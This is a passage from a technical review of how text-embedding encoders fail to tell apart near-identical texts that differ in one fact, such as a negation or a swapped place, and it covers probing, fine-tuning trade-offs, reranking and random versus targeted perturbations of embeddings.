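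| Distinction | Sentence | Altered sentence | Paraphrase scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | I saw faces continuously. | I saw faces for just an instant. | 0% |
| Motion | The faces were moving. | The faces were stationary. | 0% |
| Location | I saw faces in the center of my view. | I saw faces at the edges of my view. | 0% |
| Control | I could make faces appear at will. | I could not make faces appear at will. | 0% |
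| Negation | I saw faces. | I did not see faces. | 100% |

Each row covers 48 trials, because either sentence in a pair can serve as the original. These sentences have fewer than ten words, so an edit can go unnoticed even in a short text. MPNet, a larger encoder, handled motion and negation well but still had difficulty with duration and location.

The wording of the wrong sentence also made a large difference. Many of the results changed when Lin ran a second version of the test in which the opposite statement no longer copied the original's phrasing. An AI system wrote the templates and no human raters checked them, so they can reveal a weakness but not measure how common it is in ordinary text.

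### Places and names

The location row in the table concerns where something is in a person's view, but swapping two cities causes the same problem. According to Jina AI, "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" have a cosine of 0.988 with its encoder jina-embeddings-v3. The two queries contain the same words, so a search engine based on word counts cannot separate them either. An encoder could, because attention and position information make each token's vector depend on word order, but this one barely separates them.

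Replacing a name introduces a new word, which should be easier to detect than a swap. Lin's experiment includes altered sentences that keep their form but mention a different thing, and the encoders generally did better on these than on minimal changes of meaning. The texts in FOF-Bench are much longer. When Bubble Witch becomes Candy Crush in a short story, all the sentences about friend requests and birthday greetings stay the same. The magnesium example is more troubling because changing the metal changes the subject of the research, and a reader searching for results on magnesium has no use for the other abstract.

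### Negation

Negation has received more attention than the other edits. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) compares two edits to a long sentence from a US regulatory text. In the original, additional funding for certain grants may be available. The encoder is SONAR, which maps sentences from different languages into one shared space. Changing "may" to "may very well" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not" gives 0.98. Reversing the meaning therefore moves the embedding less than hardly changing it does. The objection about length does not apply here, because the versions differ by only one or two words. But this is a single sentence, and "very well" adds two words where "not" adds one.

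The surrounding text probably contributes to this. Kersting and colleagues also took pairs of neighbouring sentences from the US Code of Federal Regulations and had a language model rewrite the second sentence, either lightly or so that it contradicted or distorted the original. They then tested several methods of detecting the distortions, each of which could leave about half of the cases undecided. One method embedded both sentences together and used the cosine with the nearest stored pair. It missed 25% of the distorted pairs it classified. Another also used SONAR and cosine, but subtracted the first sentence's embedding from the second's before comparing, and it missed 7%. The two methods classified different cases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the subtraction removes much of what the unchanged first sentence contributes, which seems to make the change easier to detect.

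Adding "no" to a very short text can reverse its meaning and still leave the similarity score high. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) lists scores from three encoders that the researchers considered for comparing extracts from medical reports. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" scored 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, while "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" scored 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. The second encoder scored the two pairs quite differently, although the edit is the same.

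MiniLM's results in the table above are even less consistent. The control and negation rows both depend on the word "not", but the encoder failed every trial in one and passed every trial in the other. A general claim that an encoder does or does not understand negation would be hard to defend on this evidence, because the result depends on the sentence and on how closely the comparison paraphrase follows it.

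*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports the broadest test, which also bears on the length problem in FOF-Bench. Cao took the human-rated sentence pairs in STS-B, automatically negated the first sentence of each, and checked whether the negated version or the second sentence scored closer to the original. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", people gave the rewording a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. BGE-base gave the rewording 0.88 and the negated headline 0.96. Of the nine encoders in this example, eight scored the negation higher and one scored the two equally.

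The full results are less dramatic than this example. Averaged over the encoders, the share of cases in which the negated sentence scored higher was:

| Human rating of the second sentence | Negated sentence scored higher |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (different topic, or barely related) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly equivalent) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly or fully equivalent) | 23% |

When the paraphrases are close to the original and of ordinary sentence length, the correct sentence usually scores higher. The error rate is 23%, compared with 99.58% on FOF-Bench, where the rewrites are several times as long as the originals. The two studies use different encoders, kinds of edit and text lengths, so the figures aren't precisely comparable. But the contrast suggests that the near-total failure on FOF-Bench is due in large part to how much its rewrites differ from the originals. An error rate of 23%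 would still be serious in a medical or legal search.

The high score in the first row of the table may not be an error. A headline and its negation share a topic, and Cao notes that the human scale for STS-B largely grades shared topic and detail. The scale has no special rule for a sentence that says the opposite. A high score for the negated headline is useful to someone who wants all the articles about polar bears and obesity, but it can make a cache reuse the wrong answer.

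### Missing from the vector, or present and outweighed

A near-copy could score 0.99 either because the encoder dropped the changed fact entirely or because the vector records it in a component too small to change the cosine much. If the fact is missing, no later processing of the embedding can recover it, but a small component might still be readable by other means. Facts beyond the token limit are certainly missing. For all other facts, the way to find out is to train a probe.

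Zhang, Burian and colleagues (2024) did something close to this for tense in *Unveiling Semantic Information in Sentence Embeddings*. Their data contain 126 Czech sentences and almost 7,000 variations on them, including versions set in the past and in the future. They subtracted the embedding of the original sentence from that of each variation to get a vector for the change. Classifiers could recognise the changes to past and future well from these vectors alone. The changes also point in roughly the same direction for different sentences. The researchers averaged the past-tense vectors from 80% of the data and added the average to the embeddings of other sentences. With Sentence-BERT, the result had a cosine of 0.93 with the embedding of the real past-tense version. With shuffled labels, the cosine was only 0.72 to 0.78 for the two encoders in the study.

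So the vector contains information about tense, or something that goes with it. The past versions tend to contain added phrases such as "in those days", and a method that only counts words, with more weight on rare ones, recognised these classes about as well as the embeddings did. The probes may therefore have picked up the added phrases and not the verb forms. The study also does not report how similar a sentence is to its own past-tense version, so it does not show how far a change of tense moves the cosine.

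Lin's probes offer a more direct comparison because they use the same encoders and distinctions as the cosine test. For each distinction, Lin trained a probe on the original wordings and tested it on paraphrases about things that had not appeared in training. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The average over the seven distinctions was 83.9% for MiniLM, 93.5% for MPNet and 64.0% for the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

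The probes averaged 83.9% across all seven distinctions, including the four where MiniLM scored 0% by cosine. Even if they had been perfect on the other three, they would have needed to average about 72% on these four, so the vector contained at least some of the information that cosine failed to use. The probes had an advantage over cosine, because they learned from labelled examples and each looked for only one distinction. There were also only 48 test decisions per distinction. The CLIP probe for motion scored 37.5%, which means it found no cue that carried over to the paraphrases. This doesn't prove that motion is missing from CLIP's embeddings, because a different kind of probe might succeed.

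*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) uses the text encoder of a vision-language model to embed phrases with and without "not" in front, then subtracts one embedding from the other. The difference is 31% as long as an embedding, and the differences for separate phrases have an average cosine of 0.62 with each other, so the encoder evidently represents "not" in a fairly consistent way. But two vectors of length 1 that are 0.31 apart still have a cosine of 0.95. Cao found that giving more weight to the coordinates that respond to negation improved the ranking of negated sentences without changing the encoder. Reweighting can't add information to a vector, so the original embeddings must have contained information about negation.

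The evidence for F2LLM, the encoder that did badly on FOF-Bench, is weaker. Adeola's probe on pairs of its embeddings could tell entailment from contradiction 87% of the time, but the contradictory sentences in that dataset had an average cosine of only 0.30, so they were far from near-copies. Deng and colleagues also trained probes for numbers, but their results are inconclusive. They report values of adjusted R², a measure of fit, between 1.01 and 4.98. Values above 1 occur only when there are more coordinates than test sentences, and then a higher value means a worse fit.

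### How small a fact can be before cosine gets it wrong

A small construction by Lin shows how a probe can read a fact perfectly while cosine ranks the wrong text first. Take an embedding of length 1 and suppose that a single coordinate, of size $e$, records one fact, such as whether something was moving. Call the rest of the vector $c$. Because the total length is 1, the squared length of $c$ is $1 - e^2$. Now reverse the fact and leave everything else alone:

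$$v = (c, \, e), \qquad v' = (c, \, -e)$$

Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is simply their dot product:

$$\cos(v, v') = (1 - e^2) - e^2 = 1 - 2e^2$$

Suppose that a faithful paraphrase scores $r$ against the original. The altered text scores higher than the paraphrase whenever $1 - 2e^2 > r$, which is the same as

$$2e^2 < 1 - r$$

(Lin gives $c$ a length of 1 and states the condition using the similarity between the two texts' $c$ parts, which is equivalent.) A probe can still recover the fact from the sign of the last coordinate, however small $e$ is, as long as nothing else disturbs that coordinate.

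In FOF-Bench, the altered texts scored 0.9919 on average. Setting $1 - 2e^2 = 0.9919$ gives $e^2 = 0.00405$ and an $e$ of about 0.064, so the fact accounts for roughly 0.4% of the vector's squared length. The faithful rewrites scored 0.8269 on average. For an altered text to score below that, the component that records the fact would have to be more than four times as large, with an $e$ above 0.294, or about 8.7% of the squared length.

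The construction doesn't exactly fit the example of replacing magnesium with beryllium, because that swap is not a reversal. If the two metals' directions are at right angles, the cosine after the swap is $1 - e^2$, so a score of 0.9919 corresponds to an $e$ of 0.09, the same order of magnitude as in the construction.

Whether the condition holds depends on the paraphrase as much as on the fact. An $e$ of 0.13 is large enough for the right ranking when the paraphrase scores 0.97, but far too small when it scores 0.83. This could explain why close paraphrases usually outscored the altered sentences in Cao's test and long rewrites almost never did in Adeola's, even if the encoders recorded the facts equally well in both. It could also explain why MiniLM passed one test of "not" and failed another.

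Lin presents the construction as an illustration and did not fit it to any encoder. Real encoders are unlikely to reserve a coordinate for each fact, and a cosine of 0.62 between the effects of "not" on different phrases suggests that the direction varies with the sentence. But the argument also implies a limit that does not depend on how good the encoder is. If an original and its rewrite agree on every fact, and the remaining parts of their embeddings, which record style and the like, are unrelated, then a cosine of 0.83 means that the facts together make up 0.83 of the squared length. For a reversal of any one fact to score below the rewrite, that fact must make up more than 0.087 of the squared length. At most nine facts can each have a share that large, and a passage of 116 words can easily contain more than nine.

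## Whether training can make embeddings sensitive to facts

Training on few near-identical texts does little to make an encoder distinguish them, so the obvious remedy is to train it on more. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) describes a common assumption that better training data and larger models can overcome the weaknesses of embeddings on realistic queries. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail On Simple Queries* (Xu, Su and colleagues) partly supports this. Encoders of all sizes tested often missed a particular entity or event named in a query. After fine-tuning on generated examples, an encoder with 0.1 billion parameters outperformed the best 7-billion-parameter encoder.

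One objection to training embeddings to record facts more strongly is that a single vector can hold only limited information, so it must record something else, such as topic, more weakly. Xu and colleagues encountered a version of this problem, which they call the granularity dilemma.

### Near-copies as hard negatives

Adeola fine-tuned F2LLM on 66,610 sets of texts from FOF-Bench and named the result FOF-80M. The InfoNCE loss treats each original's faithful rewrite as the match and its near-copy as a hard negative. The rewrites and near-copies of other originals in the batch are additional negatives. At F2LLM's average scores and a temperature of 0.05, a softmax over just the rewrite and its near-copy would give the rewrite a probability of about 0.04, so the loss starts high and the near-copy gets most of the push away from the original.

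| Measure | F2LLM | FOF-80M |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite scores above near-copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| Mean cosine, original and rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Mean cosine, original and near-copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Precision in finding the same text in other styles (DiSC) | 98.84% | 88.36% |
| Accuracy of a three-way entailment probe | 71% | 53% |
| Correlation with ratings of summaries' factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.02 |
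| Correlation with ratings of summaries' relevance | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The near-copy still scores higher than the rewrite in about 70% of cases. Adeola also reports that 98.5% of the margins (the rewrite's score minus the near-copy's) increased, but a margin can increase while the near-copy still scores higher. About four fifths of the average increase comes from higher scores for rewrites and the rest from lower scores for near-copies. Training therefore reduced FOF-80M's sensitivity to style more than it increased its sensitivity to facts. Its sensitivity to facts did increase somewhat, since near-copies' scores fell even though scores generally rose, with contradictory sentence pairs going from 0.30 to 0.80 on average.

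The average margin is now slightly positive, at 0.033, although most individual margins are not, so the positive ones must average at least 0.11. The encoder is evidently very sensitive to some altered facts and hardly at all to others, but Adeola does not break the results down by kind of fact.

The encoder could also have learned to favor the long, florid style of the rewrites, because in training the match was always written in this style and the hard negative never was. After training, the margin barely depends on how much longer the rewrite is. This is evidence against a simple preference for length, but the encoder could still be responding to style. Adeola acknowledges this and calls for negatives written in the same style.

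### Why leaving something out lowers the score

The losses in the table result largely from how a match is defined. Write $F(T)$ for the set of facts that a text $T$ states. FOF-80M's training pairs are supposed to satisfy $F(T_1) = F(T_2)$, but entailment needs only $F(T_2) \subseteq F(T_1)$. For example, a description of someone in an orange shirt who stretches upwards entails the same description without the shirt. Similarly, a summary is faithful if it states only facts from its source, even if it omits some of them.

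No training example treats a text with fewer facts as a good match. The loss instead rewards nearly identical vectors for two texts whose facts all agree. The resulting vector, which Adeola compares to a soft hash, represents the whole set of facts, so dropping half of them changes it. Human experts gave one summary of a football article full marks for consistency, but while F2LLM scored it 0.91 against the article, FOF-80M scored it 0.45.

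Training can also raise the score of a false summary. A summary that combined names from an article about Liverpool with false claims about drug use scored 0.41 before training and 0.89 after it. Adeola picked these examples because the two models' scores differed sharply, so they don't show how common such failures are.

The fall in probe accuracy is more worrying than the fall in correlation. A probe can use information that has little effect on cosine similarity, so its decline suggests that the distinctions became harder to extract from the vectors themselves. Adeola did not test ordinary search queries, but a penalty for omission would probably hurt performance on them too, because a query usually leaves out most of what the passage that answers it states.

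### The effect on ordinary search

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, measured that effect. They fine-tuned four encoders in two ways, once on questions with matching and non-matching passages, and once on a mixture in which 19.2% of the examples were near-copies. The near-copies added a negation, swapped roles (as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog") or reversed a spatial relation. They then tested both versions of each encoder on NanoBEIR, a group of search datasets outside the training data. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results.

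| Encoder | Ordinary training | With near-copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | -8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | -9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | -8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | -40.3% |

In return, the cosine between a sentence and its near-copy fell substantially when the copy negated the sentence or reversed a spatial relation. The improvement was less clear when the copy swapped roles.

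The direction of the result is consistent, but the 40% drop comes from a single medium-sized encoder. In each near-copy training example, the original sentence also served as its own match. A sentence's cosine with itself is already practically 1, so these examples taught the encoder to push near-copies away without teaching it to keep paraphrases close. Training took only about four minutes per configuration. Ralev and colleagues presented the study at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It is better read as a warning about this recipe than as a measurement of the drop that any such training must cause.

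Training a model to handle negation can worsen its ordinary search results, and compression into a single vector is not the whole explanation, because some models without one also get worse. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several kinds of model on *NevIR* (2023), a benchmark of passage pairs that differ in a negation. Each pair has one query per passage, and a model must rank the right passage first for both queries, so guessing scores 25%. A single-vector encoder rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, but its ordinary search results deteriorated badly. The same happened to a cross-encoder, which reads the query and passage together without compressing either into one vector. Mistral-7B, a language model that ranks the passages listed in its prompt, became much better at negation while its search results stayed stable.

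Much of the damage came from training too long on negation. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the version with the best average of negation and search results, the encoder's search score was 0.20 instead of 0.06, and its NevIR accuracy fell only to 48.9%. (The search score is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR: a right passage in first place counts 1, in second place 1/2, and so on.)

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, found the same thing with a ranker that uses no embeddings of its own, only 38 features such as search scores and shared words. Trained only on NevIR pairs, it chose the right passage slightly more often than the original ranking did (56.6% against 52.3%), but its MRR was 0.31, compared with 0.58 for the original ranking. When the training also included eight other passages per query, the MRR recovered to 0.59 and the ranker chose the right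 passage 54.5% of the time.

Two further studies suggest that training an encoder to distinguish negation can leave its other abilities largely intact. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) reports an encoder that, after training with hard negatives, separated negated texts almost perfectly (0.98 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5). Its recall of paraphrased noun phrases fell from 0.704 to 0.656, but the hard negatives probably didn't cause the drop, since recall fell to 0.655 in a version trained without them. In *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music* (2026), adding a loss term that separates captions from their negations left retrieval with the original captions about as good as before.

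A harder problem for the training-data view is that the gains carry over poorly to other tasks. The encoder that van den Elsen and colleagues trained on NevIR did no better on queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers besides tulips. Only the cross-encoder improved on both NevIR and these queries. Similarly, in image search, *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP trained with hard negatives still scored 48.3%, worse than chance, when one wrong relation was added to a caption.

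### The geometric argument and its gaps

Ralev and colleagues expected a trade-off because of a proof about CLIP. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine can represent basic content and also handle attributes, spatial relations or negation correctly. For attributes, the argument goes as follows:

1. The vector for a scene with two objects should score high with each object and low with all others. The best choice is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1.
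2. An attribute shifts an object's vector slightly towards the attribute's own vector, so "red car" is the car vector plus a little of the red vector.
3. A sum does not depend on order. "Red car and black ball" and "black car and red ball" contain the same four parts, so they receive the same vector.

The sum in the first step is the solution to a maximisation that Kang and colleagues chose. They look for the unit vector $w$ with the largest value of

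$$w \cdot x_1 + w \cdot x_2 - \sum_{j \geq 3} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the objects in the scene. If all the object vectors add up to roughly zero, the answer points along $x_1 + x_2$. But their stated condition is weaker. It only requires the scene to score higher with its own objects than with others, and many vectors besides the sum do that. The cancelling to zero is also doubtful for encoders whose embeddings crowd together.

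Kang and colleagues assume that the shift points exactly along the attribute's vector, which they call a strong assumption. They show that adding random noise to the shift still does not let the embedding distinguish which colour belongs to which object. A trained encoder, however, could add a component that depends systematically on that pairing.

A small example shows that embeddings can be close to each object in a caption and still distinguish which color goes with which object. Suppose the first two coordinates stand for car and ball, and the third is spare. "Red car and black ball" has the vector $(0.7, 0.7, 0.14)$, and "black car and red ball" has $(0.7, 0.7, -0.14)$. Both vectors have a length of almost exactly 1, and both score 0.7 with car and with ball and 0 with an unrelated object. Their cosine with each other is 0.96, and Kang and colleagues require only that it be below 1.

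For negation, they require a text and its negation to score lower than any other pair, and conclude that the two embeddings must be exact opposites. Since $(-x) \cdot (-y) = x \cdot y$, two negated texts are then as similar as the originals, which breaks a further requirement that the negated texts be more similar. The contradiction is real, but a search engine doesn't need "the horse is not white" to be farther from "the horse is white" than from a sentence about gardening.

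The extension from images to text is also loose. Ralev and colleagues state their version as an informal theorem and refer to Kang and colleagues for the proofs. Under the theorem, some near-copies will defeat any fixed margin, but it doesn't specify how many. The distinction in the title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) counts against the extension, because comparing two texts involves only one modality.

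A weaker form of the argument still holds. In the 0.96 example, a paraphrase has to score above 0.96 to rank above the swapped version. In Lin's construction, if a paraphrase scores $r$, a fact must account for more than $(1-r)/2$ of the embedding's squared length for its reversal to score lower. If all the facts together account for a share of $r$, there can be fewer than $2r/(1-r)$ of them at that size. That allows nine facts at F2LLM's 0.83 and about 110 at FOF-80M's 0.982. Training an encoder to ignore style can therefore make room for many more facts, although FOF-80M uses that room imperfectly and the training makes it worse in other ways.

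Firmer limits exist for a different task, retrieving many overlapping combinations of documents. Weller and colleagues show that the number of dimensions restricts which groups of documents can be the top $k$ results for some query. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct collections that can be ranked correctly only with single vectors of exponential size, or with several vectors per text of only polynomial size. On their benchmark, fine-tuning helped single-vector models only marginally. Because the task is different, neither result proves that an encoder must confuse a text with a near-copy.

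### Re-weighting for negation

Cao avoids retraining by changing how much each coordinate counts. The method uses triplets of a text, a paraphrase and a negation. A cosine is a sum of one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's term for the paraphrase minus its term for the negation shows how much that coordinate helps to rank them correctly. Call the average of this difference over the triplets $\bar{v}_k$ for coordinate $k$, rescaled so that the largest is 1. The coordinate's weight is then

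$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar{v}_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar{v}_j}}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weights differ. On close paraphrases from STS-B, the average accuracy of eight encoders rose from 77.3% to 81.9%. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

Weights learned on simple negations added only 2.4 points on a harder benchmark that combines negations with antonyms. Learning them from 200 examples of that benchmark added 14.5 points, so the method needs few examples but has to be fitted to each kind of negation. It also still gets 18% of the simple cases wrong. Cao recommends the weights only for tasks that depend on negation and the original embeddings for everything else, so someone must know in advance which kind of task a query belongs to. Changed numbers, dates and names would each need their own solution.

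### Retrieving by cosine and checking afterwards

A search system can also leave the encoder alone and use cosine only to find candidates, which a second model then compares more carefully with the query. The cheapest such models reuse the token states that pooling would merge. Late interaction, the method behind a retriever called ColBERT, finds the most similar candidate token for each query token and averages those cosines:

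$$\text{MaxSim}(q, c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(q_i, c_j)$$

Here $q_i$ and $c_j$ are the token states of the query and the candidate, and $m$ is the number of query tokens. The drawback is storage, because a passage of 100 tokens needs up to 100 vectors.

MaxSim does a poor job of separating near-copies. Every word of "the dog bit the man" has a match in "the man bit the dog". If the candidate adds "not", each query token still has its match, and the formula doesn't require one for the extra word. Context changes the token states somewhat, but apparently too little to fix this. In van den Elsen and colleagues' tests, two versions of ColBERT scored 12.8% and 19.8% on NevIR, worse than guessing. Ralev and colleagues found that MaxSim was the strongest way to reorder ordinary search results when the encoder stayed fixed, but it scored near-copies almost as high as identical texts.

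Their alternative is a small network, called a verifier, that takes the whole grid of token-to-token cosines as input. Two sentences with the same word order produce a line of high values along the diagonal, and swapping roles breaks the line. MaxSim discards the positions of the high values, but a network can learn the pattern. A small Transformer trained together with the encoder gave near-copies much lower scores than MaxSim did and also improved ordinary search results.

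However, the near-copy test came from the same generated dataset as the training examples, and its only reported result is the average score of wrong texts. A cache would also need faithful paraphrases to score high, which a low average for wrong texts does not show. Ralev and colleagues give no running times.

Cross-encoders go further by letting attention connect the words of the query and the passage from the start. On NevIR, van den Elsen and colleagues obtained the following results without extra training:

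| Type | Model | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vector encoder | text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Single-vector encoder | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Cross-encoder | bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 43.5% |
| Cross-encoder | jina-reranker-v2-base | 65.2% |
| Language model ranking both passages | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Language model ranking both passages | o3-mini | 77.3% |

The best single-vector encoder comes close to one of the cross-encoders, so reading both texts together is no guarantee by itself.

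Bian and colleagues tested rerankers inside a search system, where the right passage also competes with unrelated ones. The first stage combined embeddings with word-based search, and a second model rescored its top 20 passages:

| Ranking | Right passage above its near-copy | Both queries right | MRR of the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 52.3% | 10.8% | 0.58 |
| With the cross-encoder bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 69.8% | 43.4% | 0.74 |
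| With the language model Qwen3-14B | 77.5% | 59.0% | 0.75 |

Unlike fine-tuning on near-copies alone, reranking improved both the choice between the two passages and their position in the list. The cross-encoder scored 55,502 pairs in 366 seconds on one graphics card, or roughly 0.13 seconds for 20 passages. Qwen took about 6.5 hours for 2,766 queries, or more than 8 seconds each. The workloads differed, so the exact ratio between these times isn't informative, but the language model is plainly too slow for a cache meant to save time.

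Qwen graded each passage from 0 to 4, and in 27% of cases it gave the two near-copies the same grade, usually the highest. Tied passages kept their first-stage order, and these ties account for 61% of the remaining errors. Where the grades differed, the ranking was right 92% of the time. A reranker also cannot recover a passage that the first stage left out of its top 20, but both passages were in the top 20 in 96% of cases. On a smaller set of 371 cases, rescoring only the top three passages gave 274 correct choices, compared with 280 for all 20.

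## Random noise and targeted perturbation

The near-copies that Adeola tested had an average cosine of 0.99 with their originals, although each changed a fact. Adding a small random number to every coordinate can move an embedding just as far, and one defence against reconstructing a text from its vector uses this kind of noise. The cosine can be the same in both cases, but the effect of a perturbation on the content depends on its direction as well as its length.

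Random noise moves an embedding in a random direction, whereas a targeted perturbation moves it in a direction chosen to produce a particular change, such as reversing one fact. In a fair comparison, both altered vectors have the same cosine similarity to the original.

### What fits within a cosine of 0.99

Let $u$ be an embedding of length 1 and $p$ a perturbation of length $r$ at right angles to it. Because $u \cdot p = 0$, the dot product of $u$ with $u + p$ is 1. By Pythagoras, $u + p$ has length $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, so

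$$\cos(u, u + p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

A cosine of 0.99 therefore corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.142. Assuming a right angle changes the result little, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to $u$.

Random noise moves an embedding only slightly along any one direction that matters, such as the one that records a fact. The noise has $d$ coordinates whose squares add up to $r^2$. Each square averages $r^2/d$ because all directions are equally likely, so the standard deviation of the movement along any one direction is $r/\sqrt{d}$. (Strictly, $d$ should be $d - 1$, because the noise has no component along $u$.) With $d = 1024$ and a cosine of 0.99, noise typically moves the embedding by about 0.0045 along the chosen direction. A targeted perturbation of the same length can move it by the full 0.142, which is 32 times as much.

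In Lin's construction, reversing a fact of size $e$ moves its coordinate from $e$ to $-e$, a distance of $2e$. Adeola's near-copies correspond to an $e$ of about 0.064, so the reversal needs about 0.127. A targeted step can move the coordinate that far within the budget. Random noise in 1,024 dimensions would need a draw more than 28 standard deviations out, which has a probability far below one in $10^{100}$. Even moving the coordinate to zero, where a probe could no longer read its sign, would need a draw 14 standard deviations out.

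The example combines a fact size from one encoder with the dimension of another. F2LLM, which produced the 0.99, has only 320 coordinates. With that many, noise moves the embedding by about 0.008 along each direction. The reversal is 16 standard deviations away, so random noise is still extremely unlikely to cause it.

Other budgets give the same ratio between the two kinds of movement:

| Cosine with the original | Length of the perturbation | Typical noise along one direction, $d = 1024$ | Largest fact a targeted step can reverse |
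|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.0014 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 0.142 | 0.0045 | 0.071 |
| 0.95 | 0.329 | 0.0103 | 0.158 |
| 0.90 | 0.484 | 0.0151 | 0.224 |

Random noise would need a length of about 4.1 to move an embedding by 0.127 along a given direction in a typical draw. The cosine similarity between the noisy and original embeddings would then be 0.24, and little of the original text would be recoverable.

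A text states many facts, so random noise has many chances to change one. Across 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, the largest shift will typically be a little over three standard deviations, or about 0.015 at a cosine of 0.99. That is enough to reverse a fact of size 0.007, roughly a ninth of the size in the example. Noise at this level could therefore damage facts that the encoder records very faintly, but nobody could predict which ones.

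*Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) adds random noise to an embedding so that the result has a chosen cosine similarity to the original. It picks a direction uniformly at random and moves the original unit vector towards it along the sphere until the cosine reaches the chosen value. It repeats this for ten directions and averages the results.

The derivation assumes that each fact has one straight direction in the space and that the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction). The first assumption is only roughly true. In the vision-language model discussed earlier, the shifts that "not" caused in different phrases had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other, so the average of many such shifts has a cosine of about 0.79 with each of them. If someone used that average as a universal "not" direction, a step of 0.142 would move a text only about 0.112 along its own "not" direction,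 less than the 0.127 needed in the example. Computing the direction separately for each text would avoid that loss.

The second assumption holds if the experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to each coordinate. It generally fails when the noise consists of typos or missing words, because the encoder determines how those errors shift the embedding.

### What noise does to a decoded sentence

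Kersting and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with SONAR, which produces embeddings with 1,024 coordinates and has its own decoder. They took a pair of sentences about the estimated costs of a proposed US rule, added Gaussian noise of length about 0.03 to each embedding, and decoded the results. They repeated this with ten different draws of the noise.

All ten decoded pairs were still about the costs of a proposed rule. The years 2023 and 2032 and the main estimate of $29 million also came through every time. The range around that estimate, "$7.7 to $87 million" in the original, was wrong every time:

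| Decoded range | Number of draws |
|---|---|
| $7.7 million to $8.7 million | 4 |
| $77 million to $87 million | 3 |
| $7,700 to $8,700 | 1 |
| $77 to 8.7 million | 1 |
| $7.70 million, "from $7.87 million" | 1 |

In nine of the ten versions, the estimate of $29 million lies outside the range given for it. Two versions also have "three to 7 per cent" in place of "three percent and seven percent discount rates", which turns two separate rates into a range.

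The result is limited evidence that noise spares the topic and damages small facts, because it covers only one pair of sentences and Kersting and colleagues list no decoding of that pair without noise. SONAR does not always reproduce a sentence exactly, even without noise. In another of their examples, it decoded "the food at this restaurant" as "the food in this restaurant".

The errors are also suspiciously alike. Two misreadings of the range account for seven of the ten draws, and the American spelling "monetized" in the first sentence became "monetised" in all ten. Noise in ten independent directions should have produced more varied mistakes and perhaps left the range intact once or twice. The decoder may well get this range wrong even without noise, in which case the noise only affected which wrong version came out. Decoding the embedding without noise would show whether it does.

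The budget is also uncertain, because SONAR embeddings do not have length 1. For an embedding of length $L$, noise of length 0.032 leaves a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + (0.032/L)^2}$, which is 0.9995 if $L$ is 1 and 0.987 if $L$ is 0.2. Kersting and colleagues list the length of each noise vector with the decodings, but not that of the embeddings. They report that higher noise levels distorted the meaning further.

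Kersting and colleagues also tried something close to a targeted perturbation. They moved the embedding of one sentence in a straight line towards that of another and decoded points along the way, each of which gave a fluent sentence. The first sentence called a restaurant's food terrible and its service slow, and the second called them excellent and prompt. A quarter of the way along, the decoded sentence still described terrible food and slow service. Halfway, the food was excellent but the service was still slow, and at three quarters the service was quick as well.

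Kersting and colleagues also tried a random step. They started midway between the embeddings of a sentence about a well-planned journey and one about a badly planned journey, then added a random vector half as long as the distance between the two. The decoded sentence was still about planning a journey, but it described a "pernicious intercontinental journey" with arrangements that were "consequently timeless". This example and the targeted one are single cases chosen as illustrations and reported without cosines, so they don't compare the two kinds of step at the same perturbation size. They fit the idea that a step in a chosen direction can change a fact and leave the rest of the sentence intact, while a long enough random step garbles the sentence.

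*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) measures how noise affects accuracy on whole tasks. Its system reasons by predicting the embedding of the next sentence instead of writing the sentence out. When the researchers applied noise with a probability of 50%, accuracy fell faster on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on their other task. They attribute the difference to the need for precise numbers.

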